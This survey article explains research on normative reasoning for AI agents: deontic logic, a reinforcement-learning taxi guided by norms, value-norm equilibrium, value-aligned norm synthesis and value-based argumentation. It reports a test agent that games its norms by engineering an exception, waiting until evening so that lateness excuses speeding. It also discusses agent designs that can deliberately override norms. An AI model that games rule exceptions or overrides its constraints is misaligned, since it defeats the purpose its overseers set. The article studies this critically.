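4. The van is in the centre, so r3 applies. No rule opposes it, and the driver must switch off the engine.

Now suppose a second van arrives with a sofa. Its driver must also switch off the engine, but r2 doesn't apply to him, so he has violated the prohibition. The program can therefore tell an exception from a violation. The insulin driver owes nothing, while the sofa driver owes a fine and still has to keep quiet.

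Chisholm's puzzle disappears if only facts can trigger a rule. Jones has not gone, so the rule against telling the neighbours he is coming applies, and the rule requiring him to tell them does not. He still has a duty to go, and he has violated it. The drawback is that while Jones is still deciding, the program can't infer that he ought to tell them, because that inference starts from what he ought to do, not what he has done. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* addresses a version in which a manager ought to review a budget. It requires the conclusions of obligation rules to be consistent with the facts used in the same derivation, so a derivation that starts from the fact that she did not review the budget cannot also conclude that she ought to. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, to represent norms as constraints that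 other considerations can pre-empt.

None of these methods explains why r2 should take priority over r1. In Fido's case, a sensible reason is that r2 is more specific. Legal systems also give priority to laws from higher authorities and to later laws. When these criteria don't settle a conflict, someone has to ask what the rules are for, and the residents' ranking of values becomes useful again.

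### What an agent does with a norm

Once a program knows which norms apply, it has to decide how much weight to give them. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives the example of a driverless taxi whose customer is waiting at the roadside. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road because there is parking nearby.

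| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

If the norms are hard constraints, a supervising program removes the forbidden actions before the taxi chooses, and the taxi drives on at 50. This approach is easy to understand and fairly easy to check. But an action that is legal now may lead to a situation in which every option breaks a rule, and a taxi that has learned only about rewards has no good way to choose between violations.

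If norms work as sanctions, each violation reduces the taxi's reward. With a penalty of 30 points, stopping on the road is worth 70 and beats driving on, which is worth 50. With a penalty of 50, stopping is worth only 50 and no longer beats driving on. The designer has to guess a penalty large enough for every situation the taxi meets, and Alcaraz objects that if rewards have no upper limit, no finite penalty can guarantee compliance. Sanctions suit norms that put a price on conduct, such as a parking charge, better than they suit a rule against driving on the pavement.

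Other agents treat norms as reasons they can override. In his review of earlier systems, Alcaraz describes agents by Castelfranchi and colleagues that recognise a norm and can then adopt it or deliberately violate it. Kollingbaum and Norman's NoA architecture labels forbidden actions without removing them, and uses them only when full compliance is impossible. A driver carrying insulin would want the freedom to override a norm if the council had forgotten to write r2, but the nurse might not want the sofa company's software to have it.

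### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's own system is for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In his analogy, the learner is Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and a second program is Jiminy Cricket, who advises him. Training proceeds in a loop:

1. After each action, the system converts the state of the taxi's surroundings into facts, such as "on the road" or "parking within 40 metres".
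2. Software models of the stakeholders, which Alcaraz calls avatars, turn the facts into arguments. In the example they represent the taxi company and the police. They use constitutive norms, which define what counts as what: a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces counts as "parking nearby".
3. For each norm, a judging program combines the avatars' arguments into a graph. The company argues that taxis may stop on the road, which attacks the norm, and the police reply that there is parking nearby, which attacks the company's argument. The judge accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats. It accepts "parking nearby", rejects the exception for taxis, and so restores the norm.
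4. If the norm stands and the taxi has not complied with it, the judge returns −1, and otherwise 0.
5. The taxi updates two separate estimates for the action it took, one of future reward and one of future violations. When it follows what it has learned, it first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the most rewarding of these.

In the example, this again leaves the option of driving on at 50 km/h. The taxi never adds the two estimates together, so no reward can offset a violation, but the taxi can still choose sensibly when every action breaks a rule. After training, the operator can remove the avatars, which keeps the company's arguments private, and investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident.

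When two arguments attack each other and the ranking of stakeholders doesn't resolve the tie, the judge can be unable to determine whether a norm applies. It then treats the norm as not applying. This default is questionable, because a cautious designer would want a safety rule to apply when in doubt.

Alcaraz tested the system on a ten-by-ten grid with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes. In the basic version, the agent earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. It earned the maximum of 140.5 in a second version and coped with a third in which a simulated human sometimes switched off the excuse for speeding. A variant of the agent that was allowed one violation took a short cut across the pavement. These results show that the parts work together, but only in a tiny world with hand-written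 facts, and Alcaraz compared the agent only with that variant.

In the second version, the agent also waited until evening to collect its passenger, because carrying a passenger in the evening counted as being late, and being late excused speeding. Alcaraz calls this unwelcome behavior norm avoidance, meaning that the agent brings about an exception so that it doesn't have to comply. He compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

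Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent also estimate whether its actions make a norm more likely to lapse. If they do, later non-compliance counts against the agent. He tested this in six small cases. In one, a tram may speed only when it is late, but it can make itself late by lingering at a stop to pick up more passengers. An agent that maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, while agents using three versions of the remedy did so in four, five and six. Alcaraz wrote the cases and the correct answers, and he concedes that readers might disagree with him about one of them.

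Writing every exception by hand would be slow, so the pipeline includes ARIA, an algorithm that learns exceptions to a known norm from examples. It averaged 91.5% accuracy on six standard datasets, slightly better than a conventional classifier, but these datasets cover subjects such as congressional votes, heart disease and types of wine rather than norms. The test closest to a real norm used 200 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and ARIA reached 98.4% accuracy on it. Alcaraz acknowledges that the pipeline offers no formal guarantees, and he has not yet tried it with the neural networks that larger environments require.

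The pipeline contains no values. An earlier system that Alcaraz helped to design scored actions against moral values and mixed the scores with the reward, but he considers this unsuitable for norms because compliance should not be negotiable. His reasoning is sound, but it leaves the taxi with a speed limit and a list of excuses, and no representation of the limit's purpose. That makes norm avoidance hard to recognise, since waiting for evening is objectionable only because it defeats the purpose of the rule.

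### Does a norm bind only because of what it promotes?

In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) want agents to understand that purpose. As in Osman and d'Inverno's model, each value has a checkable meaning in a given context, here a goal. The more an agent cares about a value, the more fully it tries to satisfy the goal.

Montes and colleagues describe norms as devices that use rewards and punishments to make some outcomes more likely than others. An agent can study those outcomes by formal analysis or simulation, then measure how far they satisfy its goals. Montes and colleagues argue that agents which can evaluate norms in this way are value-aware, unlike programs whose designers merely attach value labels to actions. In the town, software representing the nurse and the baker could simulate a month of deliveries with and without the ban, then negotiate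 over its hours. Calculating the best set of norms is a separate problem, and the proposal has not been built. Its central moral claim is that a norm "is not moral in itself", but only to the extent that its effects agree with the members' values.

Many people would reject that claim for at least some norms. One example is the norm of informing patients, which the Barcelona researchers placed under autonomy. Suppose a simulation showed that patients recovered faster when doctors concealed bad news. An agent that judged the norm by its effect on health would conclude that the norm should change, but a defender of informed consent would say that doctors owe patients the truth whatever the simulation shows.

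Montes and colleagues could reply that "patients know their options" can itself be one of the agent's goals. But a large enough gain in health would still outweigh that goal, as with Osman and d'Inverno's weighted properties. Montes and colleagues are not quite consistent on this point. They allow goals to be used to evaluate norms by the actions the norms prescribe as well as by their outcomes, which would leave room for duties, but then call the relationship between norms and values "consequential in nature".

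There is also a practical reason to treat norms as binding. If every van reconsiders the ban each night against its owner's values, the nurse is no better off than she was before the ban. For most purposes, it seems better for agents to use values when they choose or revise norms, and to follow the chosen norms when they act. But Montes and colleagues also want agents to decide when to break a norm, and the insulin delivery shows why somebody might want that.

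### When values and norms drift apart

Even well-chosen norms can stop fitting the people they govern. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, outline how a system might detect this and respond. Their basic unit is the actor, a person or organisation together with the software agent that acts for it. The person or organisation remains accountable for what the software does. Actors belong to a governing organisation, such as the council, which specifies the norms. An actor's values motivate its behaviour, and the norms regulate it. The system is in value-norm equilibrium when values and norms are aligned, so that actors can satisfy both. Ajmeri and colleagues don't expect a perfect match and suggest that some disobedience may even be desirable.

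They distinguish six types of misalignment, mostly with examples from a pandemic.

| What is out of line | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Somebody gets vaccinated despite religious principles against it |
| A person's action and a norm | Somebody doesn't wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for somebody whose values oppose it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
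| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement remains after the pandemic has ended |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Counting violations would reveal only some of these. The reluctant person who gets vaccinated still complies, and so would drivers who obey the ban only because they fear the fine. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore call for measures that distinguish people who comply out of conviction from those who comply out of fear. They also note that there is no common representation for comparing written norms with values inferred from behaviour.

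A system can respond to misalignment through norm revision, in which the organisation changes its rules, or through value reflection, in which actors reconsider how they rank their values or become aware of a value they had not noticed. Ajmeri and colleagues think a system needs both. If actors never reflect, the organisation can only respond to persistent conflict with increasingly rigid or complicated rules. If the organisation does all the adjusting, it may keep changing its rules to meet every passing demand.

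They also propose two tipping points. At the first, a shift in values forces norms to change, for example when people stop following an organisation's rules because they no longer trust it to protect their security. At the second, a norm has a lasting effect on values. After a year of quiet nights under a noise ban, residents who had never thought about noise might come to care about it, and would then object if the council lifted the ban.

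This is a research agenda with six challenges and no experiments, and nobody has yet located either tipping point in a real community. The idea of equilibrium also leaves open whether the norms or the values should change. The town could restore equilibrium by relaxing the ban or by persuading the baker to care less about his trade. A repressive society whose members have learned to approve of its rules would also be in equilibrium. Ajmeri and colleagues want value reflection to respect autonomy and pluralism, but they don't say how an observer would tell whether people had reflected on their values or had only resigned themselves to the norms.

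### Giving reasons for breaking a norm

They suggest that actors could depart from a norm in low-risk ways and justify doing so, which would give the organisation evidence about where the norm fails. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, had already simulated agents that justify their departures. In their example, Bella comes to the office without a mask. She has eczema and dislikes masks, but knows Alice cares about health, so she says only that there is no risk of infection. Alice accepts this, and Bella keeps her skin condition private.

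In the simulation, 200 agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic and decided whether to wear a mask. Half cared only about health and half only about freedom. When two agents met, each could explain its choice to the other. The listener added the explanation to its beliefs, worked out what it would have done in that situation, and accepted the explanation if the result matched the other agent's choice. Agents also learned from the approval or disapproval they received.

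Tzeng and colleagues compared three simulated societies, running each ten times for 30,000 steps. In one, agents shared everything they knew. In another, they shared the rule behind their decision, such as "no risk and meeting a colleague, so no mask". In the third, which used a framework called Exanna, they shared the rule but left out private facts unrelated to either agent's values.

| Average result | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
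|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of explanations accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Payoff, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Proportion of private information kept | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Departure from the agent's own goal, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The gain in privacy is the largest, but it follows almost directly from the design, since agents that share everything keep nothing private. The improvement in payoff is more informative. Exanna agents met more disapproval at first and then learned to depart from their own goals more often, although the difference between their rate of departure and that of agents in the society that shared everything was not statistically significant. Acceptance rose by only two percentage points. Tzeng and colleagues call this a large effect, which is possible because results varied so little between runs. However, their table prints identical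 effect sizes for acceptance and payoff, so one pair was probably copied by mistake.

The agents had an easier task than people do. They could see what type of agent they were talking to, and therefore what it valued, and none of them had to balance health against freedom. The simulation also didn't test whether explanations were candid. Bella's explanation is true, but it omits one of her reasons for not wearing a mask. So if the risk of infection rose, Alice might be surprised that Bella still wasn't wearing a mask.

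## Which norms best serve a given set of values?

A council that wants to revise its night ban could start it at midnight, exempt electric vans or require drivers to unload outside the centre. Researchers in multi-agent systems have developed two ways to calculate which norms best serve the residents' values. One scores a norm by how good or bad the action it regulates is. The other simulates a society living under the norm and scores the results.

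### Scoring a norm by the action it regulates

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) takes the first approach. It assumes that a decision-maker already knows the society's value system and has a list of candidate norms, such as "anyone who finds litter in their way is obliged to clean it up".

For each value, an action has two numbers between −1 and 1. α⁺ measures how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and α⁻ measures how praiseworthy it is to skip it. The method needs both because skipping a good action is not always bad. For example, picking up a stranger's litter deserves praise, but walking past it may not deserve blame. The only restriction is that α⁺ × α⁻ can't be positive, so performing and skipping the same action can't both be praiseworthy or both be blameworthy.

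A promotion function then turns these judgements into the degree to which a norm promotes or demotes the value:

- Obliging the action: (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- Permitting the action: ε × (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- Prohibiting the action: −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

An obligation scores the maximum of 1 when performing the action is wholly praiseworthy and skipping it is wholly blameworthy. A prohibition of the same action gets the same score with the opposite sign. The decision-maker chooses a number ε between 0 and 1 that sets how much a permission counts compared with an obligation.

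The next step converts the ranking of values into weights, which Serramia and colleagues call relevance. The lowest-ranked value gets a weight of 1, and each higher value gets 1 plus the sum of the weights below it. If there are no ties, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A norm's alignment score is how much it promotes each value multiplied by that value's weight, summed over all the values. The score of a set of norms is the sum of its members' scores.

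Finally, an integer program finds the best set of norms. For each candidate norm i, the variable xᵢ is 1 if the program selects the norm and 0 otherwise. The program maximises the sum of xᵢ × scoreᵢ under two kinds of constraint. Exclusivity constraints prevent it from selecting two incompatible norms, such as one that permits an action and one that prohibits it. Generalisation constraints prevent it from selecting a norm together with a broader one that already covers it. Both have the form xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1, which standard optimisation software can handle.

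### The litter example

Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with agents who find litter in their path. An agent can carry it to a bin, which takes time, or kick it aside, which is quick but may block or hurt someone else. The two values are civility and timeliness. Civility ranks higher, so it has a weight of 2 and timeliness has a weight of 1. Permissions count as much as obligations (ε = 1).

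| Candidate norm | Civility: α⁺, α⁻ | Timeliness: α⁺, α⁻ | Promotion of civility | Promotion of timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up litter in their way | 0.8, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up all litter they see | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick litter aside | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first score, for instance, is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. The constraints allow only one of the three norms, and the program selects the narrow obligation.

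The ranking shows only that civility matters more than timeliness, and the factor of two comes from the conversion rule. The paper does not examine other weights, but its formulas can be applied to them. If civility has weight r and timeliness keeps weight 1, the three scores are 0.4r − 0.5, 0.5r − 1 and 1 − r.

| Weight of civility (r) | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Agents may kick litter aside |
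| From 1 to 1.25 | No norm has a positive score |
| From 1.25 to 5 | Agents must clean up litter in their way |
| Above 5 | Agents must clean up all litter they see |

Anyone who ranks civility first could give it any weight above 1, so the same ranking is compatible with three different results. Which result the conversion rule produces can depend on values that have no bearing on litter. Suppose the society also holds two such values and ranks both between civility and timeliness. Civility's weight rises to 8, and the broad obligation now beats the narrow one by 3 to 2.7. Serramia and colleagues present their rule as an example and say that no universal one exists, but this result is still a good reason to estimate weights directly instead of deriving them from a ranking.

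The result depends just as much on the list of candidate norms. By the same formulas, a prohibition on kicking litter aside would score 1 at the original weights, more than any of the three candidates, but the list doesn't include it. The method also treats the absence of a norm differently from explicit permission. When r is between 1 and 1.25, the program selects no norm, which leaves agents free to kick the litter aside, yet a norm explicitly permitting this gets a negative score.

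### Adoption and divorce in three countries

Serramia and colleagues used the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey of people's attitudes, to show how the method could be applied to real data. They considered permitting or prohibiting two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and divorce when it is justified. The two values were religion and permissiveness.

Serramia and colleagues split each country's respondents into those who called religion important in their lives and those who did not, and assumed that the second group put permissiveness first. Each value's weight was its group's share of the respondents. The judgements came from answers to two other questions, which asked whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples and how far divorce can be justified. They rescaled these answers to run from −1 to 1, and used religious respondents' answers as the judgements of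 religion and the other respondents' answers as those of permissiveness. They also assumed that skipping an action is exactly as bad as performing it is good, so the degree to which a permission promotes a value equals that value's judgement of the action.

| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
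| Religion's judgement of adoption | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of adoption | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Religion's judgement of divorce | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of divorce | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |
| Recommended norms | Permit both | Prohibit both | Permit both |

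The paper prints the Swedish calculation for adoption as 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The 0.31 is a weight, the share of Swedes who call religion important, although the paper's formula puts the degree to which the norm promotes religion first and the weight second. The reversed order doesn't change the result. The calculation multiplies each group's average answer by the group's share of respondents and adds the two products. This gives the average answer of all respondents, so the recommendations would have been the same if nobody had asked about religion.

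The case is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Serramia and colleagues conclude that countries interpret the same values differently, because permissiveness is scored as opposing divorce in Albania and religion is scored as supporting it in Sweden. A simpler explanation is that the scores describe the opinions of two groups of people, and that most Albanians disapprove of divorce whether or not they are religious. The questions also don't closely match the norms. Someone can think that same-sex couples make worse parents without wanting the law to stop them from adopting. The recommendation for Albania would also prohibit divorces that are justified under the norm's own condition.

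### Can a majority's values justify a prohibition?

Serramia and colleagues present the result for Albania as the norms that best align with the participants' values. That may be accurate, but it isn't a reason to enact them. The prohibitions would restrict same-sex couples and people who want to leave a marriage, whose answers barely affect a national average. The nurse's objection to night deliveries at least concerns her own sleep. Somebody who disapproves of a neighbour's divorce loses nothing comparable, yet the method represents both objections with the same kind of number.

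Adding freedom as a third value would not reliably help, because the same majority would set its weight. A better safeguard is to exclude some norms from the list of candidates, regardless of their score. *Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, requires every candidate to be acceptable on its own before the calculation starts. Whoever draws up the list is therefore responsible for protecting minorities, and the method includes no guidance on how to do so.

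The 2023 paper acknowledges that the approach is "inherently utilitarian". It mentions the familiar objections that nobody may be able to quantify how good a norm is for a value, and that promoting values may not be all that matters when choosing norms. *Value-aligned AI* adds a third objection, that the scores of minor norms can add up to outweigh a more important one. If a norm that protects health scores 1 and is incompatible with four minor norms that score 0.3 each, the program will drop the health norm because the minor ones total 1.2.

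For this reason, Serramia and colleagues prefer the qualitative method they had developed in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). The decision-maker labels which values each norm promotes, but not how strongly. The method ranks each norm by how highly people rank the values it promotes, then ranks sets of norms by their best members, so no number of minor norms can outweigh an important one. The labels are easier to supply than numbers but contain less information. In the litter example, both cleaning obligations promote civility and not timeliness, so the labels alone can't distinguish them.

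### Scoring a norm by what happens under it

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, describe earlier versions of this method as implicitly deontological, because the decision-maker states which values a norm supports without checking the norm's results. This label is in tension with "utilitarian", but both are partly accurate. The method judges actions themselves, as a theory of duty would, and then weighs those judgements against each other, as a utilitarian weighs amounts of welfare.

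Montes and Sierra want to judge norms by their outcomes. They build on a model from *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), which defines a value as a preference between states of the world. For any two states, the model uses a number from −1 to 1 to represent how much an agent prefers the second to the first with respect to that value. Norms matter because they change which state an action leads to. For example, payday increases a worker's money by the full salary if there are no taxes, but by 80% of the salary if there is a 20% income tax.

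A path is a sequence of such steps. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference per step over all the paths that are possible under the norm:

alignment = (sum of the preferences for every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

There are usually far too many paths to check, so Sierra and colleagues draw a random sample of fixed length.

If the preference between two states is the difference between their scores, the scores of the intermediate states cancel out of the average. For example, if equality rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.3, the changes are 0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 0.1, the difference between the last state and the first. Sierra and colleagues suggest that some people may prefer steady improvement to fluctuation, but an average of such differences doesn't reflect that preference.

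Sierra and colleagues tested the model on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. They compared no tax, a tax of one third on all gains, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. The simulated players played ten rounds in each of 20,000 samples.

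If equality meant a smaller gap between the players' total gains, the incremental tax served it best when one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. When both chose at random, the gap tended to close under any norm, and no norm served equality better than the others. An agent that always cooperated and cared only about its own gain preferred no tax.

The incremental tax also has a drawback that the equality score doesn't measure. After tax, two cooperating players keep 3 each, the same as two defecting players, so the tax removes the benefit of cooperating. Real players would probably notice this, but the simulated players choose at random under every norm.

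### Searching for the best tax system

Sierra and colleagues compared norms that they had written in advance. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, leave the numbers in a norm open and have a program search for the best ones. Their 2022 paper extends the method and its main example, a simulated society of 200 agents whose initial wealth is random, between 0 and 100. The program sorts them into five equal groups from poorest to richest. Four norms govern each step:

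1. Each group pays a set percentage of its wealth into a common fund.
2. The fund grows by 5%, and each group gets a set share of it, which its members divide equally.
3. The authorities catch tax evaders with a set probability of at most 50%.
4. Evaders who are caught pay the tax and a fine.

Ten of the agents always try to evade tax. Together, the norms have twelve numbers to set: five tax rates, five shares, the probability of detection and the fine.

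Montes and Sierra measure alignment by the state at the end of ten steps instead of the average change. They define equality as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Fairness means that tax evaders end up poor, and its score ranges from 1 if all the evaders are in the poorest group to −1 if none are. A third measure multiplies the two scores and is negative if either is.

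They use a genetic algorithm, which starts with random tax systems and repeatedly combines the best ones to produce new ones. They search for the best system by each of the three measures, and also for the one that makes the lower of its equality and fairness scores as high as possible. The table shows how each system scores on every measure.

| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
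|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combined measure | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of equality and fairness | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The best system for equality reduces the Gini index from about 0.33 to 0.025. It takes between 20% and 35% from every group and returns the money roughly evenly. But most evaders end up as the richest members, because they receive their share of the fund and often avoid paying into it.

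The best system for fairness relies more on taxes and redistribution than on fines. It takes 72% and 66% from the two richest groups, where undetected evaders accumulate, and gives 42% of the fund to the middle group, which consists mostly of honest agents. It takes very little from the poorest group and returns very little to it, so evaders who fall into that group stay there. Many honest agents also become poorer, but this doesn't lower the fairness score, which depends only on evaders.

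Montes and Sierra use such comparisons to define the compatibility of values. Two values are compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least d. Equality and fairness are therefore compatible to degree 0.60 under the tax system best for fairness, but only to −0.28 under the one best for equality. The highest degree the search found was 0.74. These figures apply to particular tax systems, not to the values in general. This is useful to policymakers because they can change tax rates but not how compatible two ideals are in general. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) also search for norms that promote several values at once, and extend the problem to societies whose agents differ from one another.

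### How much does each norm contribute?

A policymaker may also want to know how much each of the four norms contributes to the alignment. To measure this, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its members. Their program adds the norms one at a time, records how much each addition changes the alignment, and averages the changes over every possible order. Until the program adds a norm, it keeps that norm's parameters at a baseline that leaves everyone's wealth unchanged: no taxes, no detection, no fines and equal shares of an empty fund.

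| Norm | Contribution to equality | Contribution to fairness | Contribution to the combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection of evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column describes the system that scores best on that column's measure, and its entries should add up to that system's improvement over the baseline. The first column's entries add up to 0.61, which matches the rise in equality from 0.34 to 0.95. The last column's add up to 0.83, but the paper reports a total of 0.88, so at least one number is probably a misprint.

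Montes and Sierra infer from the first column that taxation reduces inequality and that redistribution has little effect. The choice of baseline makes this misleading. If every group paid the same rate and nobody got the money back, the Gini index would stay the same, because everyone's wealth would shrink in proportion. Inequality falls because the fund returns the money in roughly equal shares. But equal shares are already part of the baseline, so their effect is attributed to the tax norm. The 0.03 measures only the small additional effect of departing from equal shares.

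A norm with a contribution of zero isn't necessarily useless, because it may help in some combinations of norms and do harm in others. Montes and Sierra show that this can't happen if adding a norm never lowers alignment. Their best system for equality meets that condition, but the other two systems do not.

### Comparing the two methods

The methods require different knowledge. Serramia and colleagues need a complete list of norms, the relations between them, and two judgements for every pair of action and value, which makes twelve numbers even in the litter example. The council could ask residents for these judgements. Montes and Sierra don't need anyone to judge the norms, but they need a formula for each value and a simulation of how people behave. For the night ban, the simulation would include how many vans come, how loud they are and how many drivers would ignore the rule. *Learning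 the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the formulas from people's preferences between whole courses of action, which may reduce some of this work. In its road trip example, it assumes that a trip's alignment is the sum of the alignments of its road segments.

Simulation has a clear advantage when norms affect one another. A simulation will show that a fine achieves nothing if the authorities never catch anybody. The method of Serramia and colleagues gives a fine the same score whatever the chance of detection, because it allows two norms to be only incompatible, redundant or independent. A ban that ends at six might bring every van into the centre at six, while the nurse is still trying to sleep. Scoring the ban by itself would miss this, and a simulation would reveal it only if the simulated drivers changed their schedules. The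 agents in the tax example never adapt, so fines can make evaders poorer but can't deter them. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change if agents make their own decisions.

Both methods are computationally demanding for large problems. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, prove that selecting norms under such constraints is NP-hard even before values are considered, so no known algorithm is fast in every large case. Their program stays compact, though, because the number of constraints grows only in proportion to the number of relations between norms. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) similarly proves that constructing norms from records of agents' behaviour is NP-complete.

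The search by Montes and Sierra keeps 100 candidate tax systems for up to 500 rounds and simulates each candidate 500 times. That could require about 25 million simulated histories for each measure, and the search still might not find the best system. Calculating each norm's contribution is easy with four norms, which form 16 combinations, but twenty norms would form more than a million. Scoring the actions is more practical for a council with a short list of rules whose effects it understands. Simulation is better for setting numbers such as hours and fines, if somebody can first build a believable model of the town.

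## How do values decide which argument prevails?

If the council tells the baker that the ban scored higher than the alternatives, he can still reply that bread needs flour and ask what is wrong with his argument. Researchers in formal argumentation study questions like his by working out which arguments a reasonable person could accept when arguments conflict. Some of them use values to explain why people who hear the same arguments reach different conclusions.

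### Arguments and attacks

Most of this research builds on a theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, leaves out what arguments are about. His argumentation framework consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. In his first example, two people whose countries are at war quarrel about who is blocking negotiations:

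- i₁: Your government is blocking them, because it doesn't recognise mine.
- a: Your government doesn't recognise mine either.
- i₂: But yours is a terrorist government.

The first speaker makes arguments i₁ and i₂. Arguments i₁ and a attack each other. Argument i₂, an excuse for the refusal, attacks a, and no argument attacks i₂.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. The set {a} isn't admissible because i₂ attacks a and a doesn't attack i₂. The set {i₁, i₂} is admissible, and adding any other argument would make it inadmissible, so it is a preferred extension. The first speaker wins because i₂, the last argument made, goes unanswered.

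Without i₂, arguments i₁ and a would only attack each other, so there would be two preferred extensions, {i₁} and {a}. A more cautious reasoner accepts only the grounded extension, the set that Alcaraz's judging program builds up from the unattacked arguments. Here that set would be empty, because both arguments are attacked.

### Adding an audience

Disputes about values often end in stalemate. One person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another objects that enterprise deserves its reward. Each may accept the other's point but consider it less important. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2002) represents such disagreements by assigning a value to every argument and describing each audience by its ranking of the values. If argument A attacks argument B, A defeats B unless the audience ranks B's value above A's. The attack therefore also succeeds if both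 arguments have the same value or the audience ranks neither value above the other.

Bench-Capon's main example is a case from moral philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. He enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin.

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Hal may use Carla's insulin to save his life | Life | d |
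| b | Hal infringed Carla's property rights, so he must compensate her | Property | a |
| c | Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay | Life | b |
| d | Even starvation is no defence against theft | Property | c |

For an audience that puts life first, b's attack on a and d's attack on c fail. Then a defeats d and c defeats b, so this audience accepts a and c and concludes that Hal owes nothing. An audience that puts property first accepts b and d instead.

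Bench-Capon then adds two arguments that also appeal to life. Argument e is that Hal endangers Carla, who may need the insulin when she gets home. It attacks argument a. Argument b attacks e because replacing the insulin would remove the danger. Argument f is that nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's. It attacks argument c, and argument a attacks f.

For the audience that puts life first, b can't defeat e, but e defeats a because both appeal to life. With a defeated, d and f stand, and f defeats c, so b stands too. This audience now accepts b, d, e and f. The audience that puts property first accepts b, d and f, so both audiences agree that Hal must replace the insulin.

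An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, as with b, d and f, and subjectively acceptable if only some do, as with e. No audience accepts arguments a and c, so they are indefensible. Agreement became possible because e attacks argument a by appealing to the same value that supports a. This suggests that persuading people who put life first should involve arguing from life instead of telling them to care more about property.

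"Objectively" is a strong word for this result, though, because the result depends on which arguments are on the list. If Carla were a pharmacist who didn't need insulin herself, e would no longer be on it. One audience would then accept a and c again, while the other would accept b, d and f.

### Do people judge arguments this way?

*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, a study in *Argument & Computation*, tested the model in four experiments with 256 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, none of whom had a background in logic. In the first two, students read a version of the insulin case. They stated which values each argument promoted, how important those values were, which arguments defeated which, and which arguments won. The researchers used each student's own answers to predict which arguments that student would choose as winners.

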